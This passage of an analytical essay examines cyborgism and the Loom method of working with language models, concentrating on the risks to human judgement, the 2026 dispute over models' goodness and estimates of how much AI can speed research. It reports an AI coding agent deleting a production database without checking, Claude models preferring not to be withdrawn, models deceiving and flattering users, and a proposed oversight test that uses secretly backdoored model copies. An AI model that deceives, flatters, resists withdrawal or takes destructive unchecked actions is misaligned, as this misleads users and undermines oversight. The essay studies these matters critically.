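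The diagnoses can also go well beyond the evidence. After a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted a user's production database, janus suggested that it did so intentionally, or at least subconsciously, out of anger and hurt. The agent wrote that it had guessed the command would affect only a test copy and had not checked. That explanation isn't proof either, since a model writes such accounts afterwards and they may not describe what caused the action. But an ordinary mistake would explain the deletion. Anyone who believes that anger played a part could test this by rerunning the task many times with friendly and unfriendly instructions and counting the deletions.

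Another commenter suggested why the skill might have been impressive once but not now. With early models, an excellent prompt got far better results than a careless one. To get good code, a user had to write the kind of text that would come just before a brilliant programmer's solution. Post-training now makes models produce good work by default, so a plain request is usually enough. *The Compleat Cybornaut* supports the first half of this explanation, since it says that base models need a lot of careful prompting before they do anything specific.

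This argument is convincing for everyday tasks. A current model can sort a list without a prompt that imitates a Python tutorial. The argument is weaker for unusual purposes, such as finding out how a model behaves in situations its developers didn't plan for, and janus's group now works mainly on such questions. The critic's demand for art and software doesn't fit this work very well, because someone may understand a model's behavior without being able to direct it, just as a naturalist may know a great deal about wolves without being able to control them. Outsiders can reasonably demand that the group predict what a model will do.

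### Anima Labs

The practice continues most visibly at Anima Labs, a non-profit institute in San Francisco that janus and Antra Tessera founded in 2025. Its researchers observe models in open settings, such as group chats with several models and people, because they think isolated tests miss most of what is interesting. They also build software, including Arc, which keeps withdrawn models available and lets conversations branch.

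*A conversation with Anima Labs* (2026), by the consciousness researcher Cube Flipper with Antra, Imago and janus, records a November 2025 meeting and describes how the group thinks. The group's members treat what a model says about itself as possible evidence of what is happening inside it, while most academic researchers would discount such reports. Cube Flipper is sympathetic to the group, and compares the academic attitude to restricting psychologists to questionnaires and double-blind tests. According to the account, the group's looser standards have led to accusations of confirmation bias.

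Antra theorizes that a model in training learns to represent both itself as a predictor and the character it is playing, using the same internal machinery. It can then apply to itself what it has learned about how fictional characters introspect. A common objection is that information passes through the network in only one direction for each token, so the model seems to have no way to observe itself. janus answers that the results of each step feed into all later ones, so a model writing a long text does have a loop. This rebuts the claim that introspection is impossible, but it doesn't show that any particular introspective report is accurate.

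Antra also suggests that users can cultivate a model's self-awareness by responding to signs of it instead of ignoring them. This is a flawed way to gather evidence, because a model continues in the direction its text has taken. An interviewer who responds warmly to talk of an inner life will get more such talk, whether or not it is true.

Cube Flipper asked for firmer evidence, and the group mentioned two Anthropic papers on the internal workings of language models, one of which was *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. In research on introspection, experimenters can plant a concept in a model's internal activity and check whether the model reports it. They then have a known answer to compare with the report, which they wouldn't have in an open conversation. The Anima group thinks that the abilities it is interested in appear only in very large models, whose internals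 independent researchers usually can't inspect.

Anima Labs has begun to produce more systematic work. One project has published 630 interviews with 14 Claude models, about 45 per model, about their own withdrawal from service. According to the institute, all current Claude models express a preference for continuing, and this result holds across interviewers with very different dispositions. Varying the interviewers is an improvement because it makes it less likely that one person's manner produced the answers. But the models come from the same company and share much of their training, which could make their answers similar for reasons unrelated to any preference.

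In another project, the institute examined four families of open models and reports a consistent arrangement of emotional features, such as how pleasant or intense a state is. It finds the same arrangement in base models, so post-training can't have created it. Other researchers can check this claim with their own copies of the models. If the result holds, it would be unsurprising, since a system that predicts human writing has to keep track of what the characters feel. It would not settle whether the model feels anything.

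The group's favourite example of a discovery is the unusual personality of Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024. Cube Flipper argues that nobody would have noticed it without this kind of investigation, let alone asked why the model had it or what it means for alignment. Long conversations are a natural way to notice a personality, but to show that the model was an outlier, the group would need to have readers compare transcripts from several models without knowing which was which.

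Such comparisons require access to the model. When Anthropic announced that it would stop offering Claude 3 Opus through its API, it kept the model available to paying chat users and to researchers who apply with a project outline. Antra Tessera welcomed this but questioned whether the added friction serves a purpose, saying that open exploration by the community had already led to successful alignment research. Withdrawing a model is a particular problem for tacit knowledge because part of what a user has learned is specific to that model, and other people can't check it once the model is gone.

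### A test of predictive skill

A forecasting study could test most of these claims. Before a new model comes out, the organizers would write several hundred prompts and a question about each, such as how many of 100 continuations will contradict the speaker. Participants would register their forecasts before a program generated the continuations. The prompts should include ordinary tasks as well as the long, strange documents that Loom users prefer.

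The score could be the squared difference between the forecast and the result, so lower is better. If 70 of the 100 continuations contradict the speaker, a forecast of 60 per cent scores 0.01 and a forecast of 30 per cent scores 0.16. The organizers should also score simple rules, such as assuming that the new model will behave like the previous one. Experienced users who can't score better than that rule have learned how old models behave, but not how to anticipate new ones.

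Comparing experienced users with beginners would not be enough, because people who choose to spend a thousand hours on Loom may have been unusually perceptive to begin with. The study should also randomly assign people with no experience to forty hours on Loom, forty hours of ordinary chat, or forty hours with a written guide by expert users. If Loom practice works better than chat, people probably learn something extra from the tree of samples. If the guide works as well as either kind of practice, the experts' knowledge is useful but not tacit, because they can put it in writing.

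Each forecaster should also name the prompt feature they think matters most. The organizers would then change only that feature and run the prompt again. This would separate users who can both predict and explain from those who can only predict, like the people who expected the shock but named the wrong syllables. This distinction matters for safety because a developer needs to know the right cause to fix a fault.

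The claim about oversight needs a different exercise. The organizers could prepare 100 copies of a model, secretly train five of them to behave badly in some rare situation, and give each participant a fixed time with every copy. The organizers would have to count false alarms as well as successes, because a participant who catches four of the five but also suspects 19 of the 95 normal copies is right about only 17 per cent of the copies they report. With five false alarms instead of 19, the figure is 44 per cent. If experienced users reached the second result and beginners only the first, janus's claim about overseers would have solid support, and developers would have a good reason to hire experienced users for oversight.

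## Whether the human stays in control and keeps sound judgement

Experienced users can oversee a model only if practice has left their own aims and judgement intact. Readers questioned whether it would as soon as *Cyborgism* appeared. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, thought the most fundamental objection to becoming a cyborg was that nobody knows how to tell whether a person keeps control of the cyborg they become part of.

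Kees agreed that this was important, and asked whether Krueger worried more about cyborgs than about other systems with a human in the loop. Kees said the whole point of the agenda was to find systems in which the human stays fully in control, unlike in delegation to agents. The agenda therefore couldn't succeed without an answer, and Kees admitted that it didn't yet have one.

The comparison with other systems is fair, but cyborgs may have no earlier opinion to check the result against. A manager can form an opinion before reading an AI agent's report and then compare the two, whereas a researcher on Loom forms an opinion while reading and choosing the model's text.

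### Goals that neither partner brought

One commenter thought a person might stop being themselves as a cyborg, but saw this as a personal matter, separate from whether the cyborg would be safe. Another replied that safety was the problem, since someone who merges with a model without understanding the process may not end up in charge. A further reply predicted that a new set of goals would emerge that neither human nor model had before, rather than a struggle between the two.

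This could easily happen. For example, a researcher might enjoy surprising ideas and tend to keep the most striking of eight passages. A base model is likely to follow a striking passage with another one, so after fifty choices the text may be far from the original question. The pair would then have behaved like a system that seeks strangeness, even though the researcher didn't want to leave the question behind and the model had no goal.

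Another commenter, who was enthusiastic about cyborgism, objected to Kees's claim that only the human steers. The commenter wrote that the claim captures an important truth but is false without qualification, because steering also happens within the text the model contributes. That text already expresses values the model learned from human writing, and the characters in it sometimes pursue goals. A user who only chooses among passages supplies a percent or two of the information in the finished text, which supports the objection.

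Feeling in control doesn't prove that someone is. One commenter reported feeling most completely themselves when mixing their thoughts with AI Dungeon's output, as if it were opening parts of their mind they hadn't known about. That may be accurate, but someone whose aims had drifted might well report the same feeling.

An experiment could give "control" a more definite meaning. The organizers would randomly assign forty researchers to argue for or against a plan, and give half of each group one model and half another. Readers who didn't know the assignments would then score each finished text from −10 (firmly against) to +10 (firmly for). Suppose the average scores came out like this:

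| | Assigned to argue for | Assigned to argue against |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | +7 | −2 |
| Model B | +2 | −7 |

Changing the assigned side moves the average by 9 points, and changing the model moves it by 5. The researchers have most of the control here, but the model clearly affects the average too.

The experiment works only for people with a fixed goal. janus expects a text's purpose to change during a session, and then there is no original goal to score against. A researcher might start out wanting a test for hidden abilities and finish wanting to study how models describe themselves. That change could be ordinary learning or drift. One check is whether the researcher still endorses the new goal after several days away from the model, for reasons that make sense to someone who hasn't read the session.

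Even a user with complete control would only gain more power to pursue their own aims. Another commenter worried that people with unlimited power tend to go wrong, and that designing guardrails for them would bring back the alignment problem in a harder form.

### What stable preferences change

Kees's claim was about simulators. But a post-trained model has a fairly stable personality, and its preferences can influence the text when a user works closely with it.

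Even a slight preference matters if it always favours the same conclusion. Suppose each passage moves a text one step towards or away from some conclusion, with equal chances. After 100 passages, the text will typically be about 10 steps from where it began, because most of the steps cancel out. If a preference makes 60 in 100 passages move towards the conclusion, the text will end up 20 steps closer on average. After 400 passages, the unbiased text will typically be about 20 steps from where it began, while the biased one will be 80 steps closer to the conclusion on average. The gap widens because chance movement grows with the square root of the number of passages, while the effect of the preference grows in proportion to that number.

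The user would have trouble noticing the bias early on. In the first 25 passages, the biased model would take about 15 steps towards the conclusion, but an unbiased model would also take at least 15 about a fifth of the time. Kees's own account of what makes agents powerful describes the same effect, in which many small steps in the same direction add up.

Base models also have consistent biases, for instance towards common errors. But these depend heavily on the prompt, so a user can often escape them by changing the kind of document. A post-trained model keeps its personality across documents and offers less variety to choose from.

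One advantage of stable preferences is that, as Kees points out, people often find an agent easier to predict than a simulator, because they can reason from its preferences. A researcher who knows that a model tends towards cautious conclusions can correct for this. But researchers can correct only for preferences they have identified, and Kees's original worry was that an AI system's preferences are hidden inside its network. With a post-trained model, a cyborg can claim at most that the human has the most influence.

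### When human input stops helping

The balance between human and model also changes as models improve. *Cyborg Periods*, an early 2023 essay by Jan Kulveit and a co-author, divides the history of each field into up to three periods.

| Period | Who does best | Examples from the essay |
|---|---|---|
| Human | People clearly outperform AI | Alignment research, high-level decisions in organizations |
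| Cyborg | Teams of humans and AI outperform either alone | Visual art, programming, trading |
| AI | AI systems, with human help adding nothing or doing harm | Chess, go, shogi |

Kulveit and his co-author expect different fields to go through these periods at different times, and some fields may skip the middle one or never reach the last. They think even a short cyborg period could be decisive, because people working with AI would have more power than before and a better idea of what very advanced systems will be like, while still making the main decisions. Once AI systems are clearly more powerful, it may be too late to change course. They therefore recommend practising in human-AI teams beforehand, and give cyborgism as a good example.

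A chess player paired with a strong program can do worse than the program alone, even though the player could always play the program's move. A commenter explained why. Suppose that when player and program disagree, the player is right once in a thousand times. Overruling the program every time would produce 999 mistakes to avoid one. The player helps only by recognizing the rare exceptions, and may have no reliable way to do so.

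The same commenter suggested defining the periods by the best way to spend a project's budget. Given $1,000, it would be best to spend it all on people in a human period and to split it between people and computing in a cyborg period. In an AI period, moving even one dollar from computing to people would make the result worse.

During a cyborg period, a researcher who corrects the model usually improves the work, so staying in control also helps performance. In an AI period, each correction hurts performance, and groups that stop correcting their models get ahead of those that continue. The human may then keep a formal veto but have strong reasons not to use it, even if no model tries to seize control.

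Chess is a special case because the rules define winning. Choosing which future to aim for depends partly on what people want, and the commenter noted that human preferences would remain valuable even to a well-aligned system that was better at everything else. People could in principle still choose the goals after losing control of how they are pursued, but they would have to understand the options well enough to have sensible preferences about them. *Cyborg Periods* also mentions that automated persuasion could affect research by making some lines of thought unpopular. The model could then have altered a researcher's judgement even if the researcher still made every choice freely.

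### Immersion and lost sleep

The first warnings about judgement came from people who had tried something similar to janus's method. The commenter Flipnash had tracked branches with git, a program for storing versions of code. Flipnash described a state in which the barrier between one's own thoughts and the generated text disappears, much as a player stops noticing the game controller.

In this state, an unkind remark from a generated character can really hurt. Flipnash also warned that models continue negative thinking when the text is negative, and that it is easy to lose sleep, especially for someone who feels responsible for the world's problems. Flipnash advised sleeping, steering the text towards solutions, and abandoning despairing branches.

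janus had experienced the same merging of thought and text, and had deliberately designed interfaces to encourage it, since a good interface should be "invisible". But janus had found some protection in seeing many continuations at once. When a character says something cruel in one branch and something kind in the next, it is obvious that neither remark reveals a settled truth. janus contrasted this with ordinary chat, where a single reply looks just like a message from a person and users can become attached to the character.

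The aim of making a tool feel like part of the user's own mind conflicts to some extent with the aim of reminding the user that the text is arbitrary. Kees's proposed neocortex prosthesis would take the first aim much further.

Seeing many branches also protects users only against things that vary between branches. If a post-trained model is warm and agreeable in all eight branches, the warmth looks more like a fact about the model, though it could instead be a manner that training has produced. janus acknowledged a related limit and admitted to still being affected by generated text that felt true.

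janus thought that only psychologically healthy and resilient people should become cyborgs, and that they should understand how disturbing it can be. When another commenter raised the risk of escapism, janus suggested relying on people who care more about solving alignment, and expected few of them to lose themselves in the fun because the experience keeps reminding them why the problem is urgent. janus reported no lasting harm from far more than a few hundred hours of use. That is one person's account, and the comments don't say how anyone would measure resilience before someone starts.

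### The dispute of 2026

Three years later the concern had moved from users' wellbeing to their beliefs. The best-known case involved davidad, who directs a programme on safe AI at the British research agency ARIA and had long taken the risk of extinction from AI very seriously. He debated his change of mind in *Dialogue* with Gabriel Alfour, a co-founder of Conjecture, who argued against it.

A natural abstraction is a concept that very different minds would arrive at because the world is organized that way. davidad believes that what it means to be good is such a concept, and that the leading models came to understand it sometime between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. He has long thought that a system could become a brilliant strategist without learning any morality, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did. But he now believes that the most efficient way to build a capable system involves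 having it learn nearly all human concepts and make them more coherent, and that this makes alignment much easier.

davidad said openly that his confidence had returned over the previous year "as a result of talking to LLMs about it". He didn't think existing benchmarks measured the quality well. In his view, people with more than 1,000 hours of experience, such as janus and himself, can get a pretty good sense of a new model in about two hours.

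Vendrov, in *Ivan Vendrov's Shortform*, found this strange and said that janus seemed to have reached a similar view in a similar way. He argued that if they are wrong, models have convinced one of the people best placed to know better that the models would remain good at any level of intelligence, which is a very bad sign. If they are right, he said, technical alignment is basically solved and alignment researchers can stop working on it.

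Vendrov later agreed that his summary didn't represent davidad fairly, and added a quotation. davidad's position is more cautious than the second half of the dilemma suggests. He told Alfour that models often try to deceive their users, that they don't reliably act on their understanding of good, and that he wouldn't trust them with critical tasks. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, by Vals and davidad, he puts the remaining risk at 5 to 8 per cent and calls it unacceptable. He thinks models are "in the right basin", meaning that further development will probably improve their values, but he doesn't claim that they are already good enough.

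In the replies to Vendrov, one participant worried that talking to AI systems too much had worsened janus's judgement, but allowed that outsiders might be missing something real. The main evidence was janus's support for the comment an AI agent had posted on *Simulators*. Another participant answered that this showed a difference in taste, not delusion. Some participants used psychiatric language about janus, but a disagreement over the quality of a forum comment can't support a diagnosis.

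janus's defenders said that long fascination with models ruins some people's thinking and improves others', and put janus in the second group. How much the skill has produced is itself in dispute, and good ideas in the past wouldn't guarantee sound judgement about a particular model now.

Several participants suggested explanations between manipulation and a solved problem:

- **Affection.** People who spend years on a subject and build their identity around it tend to love it and play down its ugly side. The commenter who suggested this gave economists and capitalism as an example, and people fascinated by war. Such people usually do know more than others about their subject.
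- **Trust in niceness.** Some people trust anyone who seems nice a little too much. The longer they talk to a pleasant model, the harder they find it to imagine that it could betray them.
- **Ordinary overconfidence.** The conversations may be real but weak evidence, and davidad may have drawn too strong a conclusion for reasons that have nothing to do with models. Current models may also behave well because alignment researchers worked hard on them.

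Any of these could be true of someone no model has tried to manipulate. They would also leave alignment researchers with plenty of work.

### What a good impression is worth

Whether long conversations are evidence that a model is good depends on what people would have concluded if it were not. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model is good in davidad's sense, and that a good model would convince 90 per cent of long-term users. If a merely pleasant model would convince 60 per cent of them, one convinced user should raise that chance only to 27 per cent. If a merely pleasant model would convince 10 per cent, the chance should rise to 69 per cent. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, but the size of the update depends almost entirely on how often a merely pleasant model would convince people.

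Alfour gave reasons to expect that rate to be high. He argued that even clever people's minds adjust to whatever they spend time with. They come to associate things that often appear together, develop tastes for fine differences, and start to imagine the other party's reaction when they think. For the same reason, he would distrust a strong impression from someone who had spent 90 per cent of their time on a forum with a single point of view. davidad agreed that this adjustment happens, but said that models adapt to their users much faster than users adapt to them, and that he had deliberately increased his own adjustment to learn more.

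The people who keep using a model are also not typical of those who start. Suppose 20 of 100 new users find a model trustworthy. A year later, 16 of those 20 and 8 of the other 80 are still talking to it for hours a day. Two-thirds of the experienced users then find it trustworthy, although nobody has changed their mind. Alfour and davidad both recognized this effect, since people who can't get sensible output from a model tend to stop using it.

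davidad's history can support either side. He told Vals that he had believed in a natural tendency towards good values back in 2012, and had given the idea up after a program defeated a Go champion in 2016. A model therefore didn't talk him into a completely new belief. But Alfour said that he and others had expected the change, and he thinks models amplify what each person brings to the conversation. To the extent that observers could predict the conclusion from the person and the activity, the conclusion tells them little about the model.

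Commenters on *Dialogue* disagreed sharply about deception. One advised users to insist on honesty and learn to detect increasingly subtle deceptions so they can push back. Another called this advice harmful, because a user who stops finding deceptions has more likely reached the limit of their ability to see them than stopped being deceived. If a user goes from catching 20 deceptions a month to catching 2, the model may be deceiving them a tenth as often, or it may be deceiving them just as often while they detect a tenth as many. The first commenter replied that they still found subtle deceptions every day and had never treated their absence as proof of honesty.

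Alfour was willing to count impressions as evidence if they came from a suitable source, such as tests that placed models in many realistic moral situations and recorded whether they acted well. This seems the best way forward. Experienced users could predict the results, and the accuracy of their predictions would show how reliable their two-hour impressions are. Even a good record would apply only to current models. As one participant in Vendrov's thread pointed out, it is hard to see what evidence could show that these models' good behaviour would carry over to a very different kind of AI.

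### Measurements of flattery and persuasion

Researchers have measured both flattery and persuasion, though mostly in people with far less experience of models than janus or davidad. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) tested five AI assistants. In one task, the assistants commented on a piece of writing, and the researchers changed only whether the user claimed to like it. The comments were more positive when the user claimed to like the writing and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it. The assistants also often gave up correct answers when a user asked whether they were sure.

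The same team examined the human judgements that developers use in training. People were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's views, other things being equal. RLHF can therefore train models to flatter users even if no developer wants it. The team studied models from 2023, and developers have since worked on the problem.

Cheng, Lee, Khadpe and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that, across 11 models, AI endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict of their own, a flattering model left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more. Users' trust in a model is therefore a poor guide to whether it is helping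 them think.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people. Each participant talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, and the experiments measured how far participants' opinions moved. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51 per cent, and prompting increased it by up to 27 per cent. Tailoring the message to the individual mattered less. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

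None of this directly measures the effect on expert users. The persuasion experiments used models instructed to change people's minds, which a researcher exploring ideas doesn't ask a model to do. The conversations were also about politics, not a model's account of its own character.

Experience with language models could protect a user's judgement or weaken it. An experienced user knows that models flatter and can recognize the usual signs, but has also had hundreds of times more exposure than someone in an experiment, often to models trained on people's approval. It would be unreasonable to assume that a thousand hours of use makes anyone immune, or to infer from these studies that a particular researcher has lost their judgement.

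Base models are not trained to win approval, so the flattery results apply to them less directly. On Loom, though, the researcher chooses which passages to keep, and this can introduce a similar bias. If half of the generated passages support the researcher's favourite theory, and the researcher is twice as likely to choose one that does, about two-thirds of the chosen passages will support it. The finished document then looks like a long independent argument for something the researcher already believed.

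### Safeguards and their costs

The easiest precaution is for users to hide their own opinion. A researcher who wants criticism can present a draft as a stranger's work, or submit it twice with opposite views of its quality and compare the replies. Submitting twice doubles the reading, and earlier messages may still reveal the author.

Writing down the goal and the current belief before a session takes a few minutes and lets the researcher see afterwards what has changed, but a fixed goal discourages the open-ended exploration that makes Loom useful. Repeating an important session with another company's model helps to reveal the first model's biases. This takes about as long as the original session and won't reveal a bias that both models learned from similar data.

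Breaks give users a chance to notice changes in themselves. The commenter who recommended pushing back on deceptions had twice stopped using models for a week, in late 2024 and in 2025, and talked to people before deciding whether to continue. Taking a week off every three months reduces the time spent with models by about 8 per cent. The same commenter warned that users whose beliefs have already changed may not be able to reverse the change by becoming suspicious of those beliefs.

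Outside review doesn't depend on the researcher's self-knowledge. The researcher restates the conclusion in their own words, without the transcript, and a colleague who took no part decides whether the reasons are good. This takes a second person's time and may lose ideas that the researcher can't yet explain. The colleague also needs different habits from the researcher's. One participant in Vendrov's thread was especially worried about AI companies, where everyone talks to the same powerful internal models all day and may pick up the same distorted ideas from one another.

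A colleague could measure how much deception users miss by planting false claims in some of the model's replies and counting how many the users catch. Somebody would have to write plausible falsehoods and correct them afterwards, and users must not know which sessions contain them if the count is to be accurate.

The most drastic proposal is to keep some alignment researchers away from models altogether. Vendrov called for a strategic reserve of such people. davidad had been recommending something similar since late 2024, in case models compromise the thinking of everyone who uses them. He told Alfour that he would have stayed away from models himself if he had cared only about his own judgement. If models made researchers 50 per cent more productive, keeping a tenth of them away would reduce the field's output by about 3 per cent.

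That is a small sacrifice for the protection a reserve would give, but a reserve would be hard to maintain. Its members would still read colleagues' work, some of which contains passages that models wrote and experienced users selected. One participant planned to stop reading anything by janus for this reason, and suggested that someone with strong defences rewrite the useful ideas for others. Such strict isolation would cut the reserve off from much of the evidence about how models behave. Its members could judge whether an argument for trusting a model is sound, but would have to rely on other people's observations of the model.

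## How much alignment research could be sped up

How much alignment research loses by keeping some researchers away from models depends on how much everyone else gains by using them. Kees and janus didn't claim that cyborgism had achieved much by 2023. Their evidence was mostly anecdotal, and janus had gotten little direct help from GPT-3, partly because alignment research is hard to contribute to at all.

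janus had still tried the model on a fair range of research tasks. GPT-3 drafted forum posts from outlines and described possible futures. It was good at inventing elaborate schemes for training an aligned system with human or AI feedback, and at naming the abstractions in them. It was not quite strong enough to be very useful for technical work such as formalizing ideas. janus thought that stopping after six months of intensive use had been largely a mistake. Even the most experienced user therefore had little to report about what years of practice would do for research.

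janus expected the next models to help much more. Kees was more cautious about the size of the possible gain, and wrote that merely doing existing kinds of work faster "will only buy us so much". Several commenters made a similar point with a formula from computing.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law gives the overall speedup when only part of a job gets faster:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the improved part, s is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is how many times faster the whole job becomes. If the job used to take one unit of time, the unimproved part still takes 1 − p and the improved part now takes p/s. Dividing the old total time by the new total time gives S.

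If a model makes 30 per cent of a researcher's work five times faster, the whole takes 0.7 + 0.06 = 0.76 of the original time, so the research goes 1.32 times faster overall. The last column of the table shows the maximum overall speedup, which assumes the improved part takes no time.

| Share of the work improved (p) | Twice as fast (s = 2) | Five times as fast (s = 5) | No time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
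| 10% | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.11 |
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.32 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.67 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 3.57 | 10.00 |

One commenter on *Cyborgism* argued that a researcher who delegates half of their work to a model can at most double their speed, and that a tenfold speedup requires delegating 90 per cent.

Another commenter thought the law explained why agents would beat simulators. The human's share of a cyborg's work can't be sped up, just as extra cooks can't shorten a cake's time in the oven. This commenter would be very surprised if cyborgism sped up research by even 50 per cent. Someone replied that fully automated systems would win eventually, but that nobody knew how far human-steered AI could go in the meantime. A third commenter pointed out that the same bottleneck limits the damage a badly steered cyborg can do.

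Even if Loom made the affected work five times faster, that work would have to take up 42 per cent of a researcher's time to produce an overall gain of 50 per cent.

A fivefold speedup is also a lot to expect from a method that relies on reading. Suppose a researcher reads 250 words a minute and would need six minutes to write a good 75-word paragraph unaided. Reading eight generated paragraphs takes 2.4 minutes, so choosing one is 2.5 times as fast as writing it. Reading thirty takes nine minutes, which is slower than writing. If such paragraphs make up 30 per cent of the work, the researcher works 1.22 times as fast overall when reading eight options for each paragraph, and 0.87 times as fast when reading thirty. These figures assume that the researcher benefits as much from choosing a paragraph as from thinking it through.

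The law compares two ways of doing the same work, so it doesn't cover the new kinds of thinking that Kees mainly hoped cyborgism would produce. If one research direction in ten succeeds and each takes a year to explore, a researcher will need ten years on average to find a good one. If long sessions with a model helped the researcher choose better, so that one direction in five succeeded, the average would fall to five years, and progress would double without any direction taking less time to explore.

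This is a way around the limit, but it needs its own evidence. The clearest example so far is chain-of-thought prompting, which heavy users of GPT-3 understood early. That was an insight into how language models work, and a comparable insight into how to align a powerful system is much harder to find.

### Wentworth's critique

In March 2023, a few weeks after *Cyborgism* appeared, the alignment researcher John Wentworth published a critique of AI tools for alignment research in general. He accepted that such tools could help, citing web search as a good example, but complained that nearly everyone he had heard planning to build them lacked the right background.

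He compared them to the founders of a start-up that makes products for biology laboratories. He guessed that if none of the founders has done much laboratory work, their chance of making something really useful falls by a factor of about ten, and that if they also neglect to study their users, it falls by a factor of a hundred or a thousand. He thought many toolmakers had turned to tools to avoid the hard problems, and advised them to work on those problems first. Suitable partners for them were very scarce, since he estimated that the number of people with more than a couple of years' experience of the central problems was in the low dozens.

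Wentworth went through four tools that such people might offer him:

- **A program that produces random ideas.** He replied that if alignment researchers have enough of anything, it is random ideas.
- **A better programming environment.** This would be useful, but he could code an experiment in hours or days, while working out which experiment was worth running took weeks or months.
- **A theorem prover.** It could tell him that a definition didn't let him prove what he wanted, but not how close the definition was to being right.
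- **A model trained to turn vague concepts into precise definitions.** He expected its training examples to be poor, because whoever chose them wouldn't know what a robust definition looks like.

The second case fits Amdahl's law well. If coding takes two days and choosing the experiment takes thirty working days, a tool that made coding instant would speed up the project by only 7 per cent. A researcher who codes all day and thinks in the evenings would gain far more from the same tool.

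The first case is the one relevant to Loom. Wentworth argues that nearly all possible ideas violate some constraint that an expert already knows about. If one generated idea in 500 satisfied those constraints, and rejecting each of the others took a minute, the researcher would spend more than eight hours finding it. That idea may still be wrong for reasons nobody has thought of yet.

Wentworth pointed out that web search hadn't made researchers a hundred times more productive. The most important thinking still goes through a human, which limits how much any tool can help. He found it plausible that tools could speed up the slowest steps of research on the hard problems by a factor of two, and put five to ten at the optimistic end. He thought such gains would probably be easier to get in general writing or coding.

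Wentworth expected the larger gains to be about as difficult as training many researchers as good as the Nobel laureates from before the Second World War. Both require someone to work out what excellent researchers do but can't explain, and then pass it on. This is close to janus's interest in tacit knowledge, but Wentworth wanted to study the tacit skills of researchers, while janus emphasizes the skills of people who use models.

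He suggested building tools that display what good researchers keep in their heads. While working through a proof, for instance, they often have a concrete example in mind, and while writing they keep track of what a reader will be thinking. Putting these thoughts on a screen would free up the researchers' memory and make the thoughts easier to share. He advised building the first version for one person or a few, and making them much more productive before helping anyone else.

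### Replies to Wentworth

The best defence of generated text came from a commenter who admitted to not having tried it. The commenter argued that people find it hard to change direction when they think, because each thought tends to lead to a similar one. In the commenter's view, text from a model is close enough to the subject to be relevant and odd enough to suggest a direction the researcher wouldn't have taken. The commenter described this as widening a narrow cone of possible next thoughts, and said that a tool called Loom seemed well suited to it.

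Another participant objected that random ideas can't solve a problem with many dimensions. If a solution depends on getting a hundred yes-or-no choices right, there are about 10³⁰ combinations to try. But in the cone picture the researcher still does the searching, and the text only affects where the researcher looks next, so most of it can be wrong without doing harm.

This reply answers the objection about random ideas, but it describes a smaller benefit than *Cyborgism* does. The commenter expected language models to make brainstorming easier but not to increase productivity massively, and saw a risk that researchers would shift from working out how things work to pursuing ideas that sound right. A conversation with a colleague provides the same stimulation, but it takes up the colleague's time.

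Someone else argued that the field needed stranger ideas because it hadn't yet settled on its basic concepts. Wentworth replied that he would welcome new approaches if the people behind them understood the constraints. By this standard, people have to be good alignment researchers before they can be good cyborgs.

Jacques Thibodeau, who was building such tools, agreed with most of the critique. He had already taken six months away from tools to gain experience of alignment research, and didn't think that was enough. He planned to keep doing both, so that he could learn what to build from the difficulties in his own research and would always have at least one user. He was aiming for a speedup of at least ten times or, failing that, tools that led to particular breakthroughs, and was still unsure when to give up if neither came. By Amdahl's law, a tenfold speedup would require that no more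 than a tenth of researchers' present work continue at its old speed.

Another commenter thought Wentworth was too hard on inexperienced toolmakers and guessed that they were 30 to 80 per cent less likely to succeed. They also looked for a single product that had tripled researchers' output and couldn't find one. The best candidates were mathematical software as a whole and Google Scholar, which had perhaps multiplied output by 1.3 to 2.

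The commenter also proposed testing any claim that a tool has tripled someone's output by asking whether that person would get more done in three hours with the tool or in nine hours without it. Few people would choose three hours with a search engine over nine hours without one. janus's account of GPT-3 doesn't suggest that it would have passed this test either.

Wentworth's remarks about particular tools applied to the models of early 2023, and later models are much better at coding and proofs. That increases s, the speedup on those tasks, but doesn't change p, the share of research time they take up. If choosing the right question takes most of a conceptual researcher's time, a better coding model helps only a little, unless it also helps choose the question.

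### Two trials with software developers

Most experiments on how AI affects skilled work have been about programming. The best known is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), which recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks they needed to do, each taking about two hours. The researchers then randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most of the developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

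Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. Before the study, the developers had predicted that AI would cut the time by 24 per cent, and afterward they still believed it had cut the time by 20 per cent. Specialists in economics and machine learning had expected a cut of nearly 40 per cent.

The gap between belief and measurement matters more for cyborgism than the slowdown does, because janus's evidence about GPT-3's usefulness is also a user's impression of their own work, as are the reports from testers of Loom-like tools. Even on short tasks with a definite end, experienced professionals can be wrong about whether a tool speeds them up or slows them down.

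The slowdown itself applies less well to alignment research. The developers were fixing known faults and adding planned features in very large codebases, and another developer usually reviewed the result. Someone trying to define what it means for a model to be honest has no comparable standard for checking the work, and may spend months on the problem without knowing whether it is solvable. The developers also gave instructions to assistant models, whereas a Loom user chooses among a base model's continuations. Almost half of the developers had used Cursor before, but few people have practiced with any tool as much as janus has.

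One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that large, open-ended tasks were awkward to submit, so the study received neatly defined ones instead. The participant also held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The excluded work most resembles research, and the participant thought AI might have helped more with it.

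Becker and colleagues work at METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. A second experiment there began in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first study, who submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the results in February:

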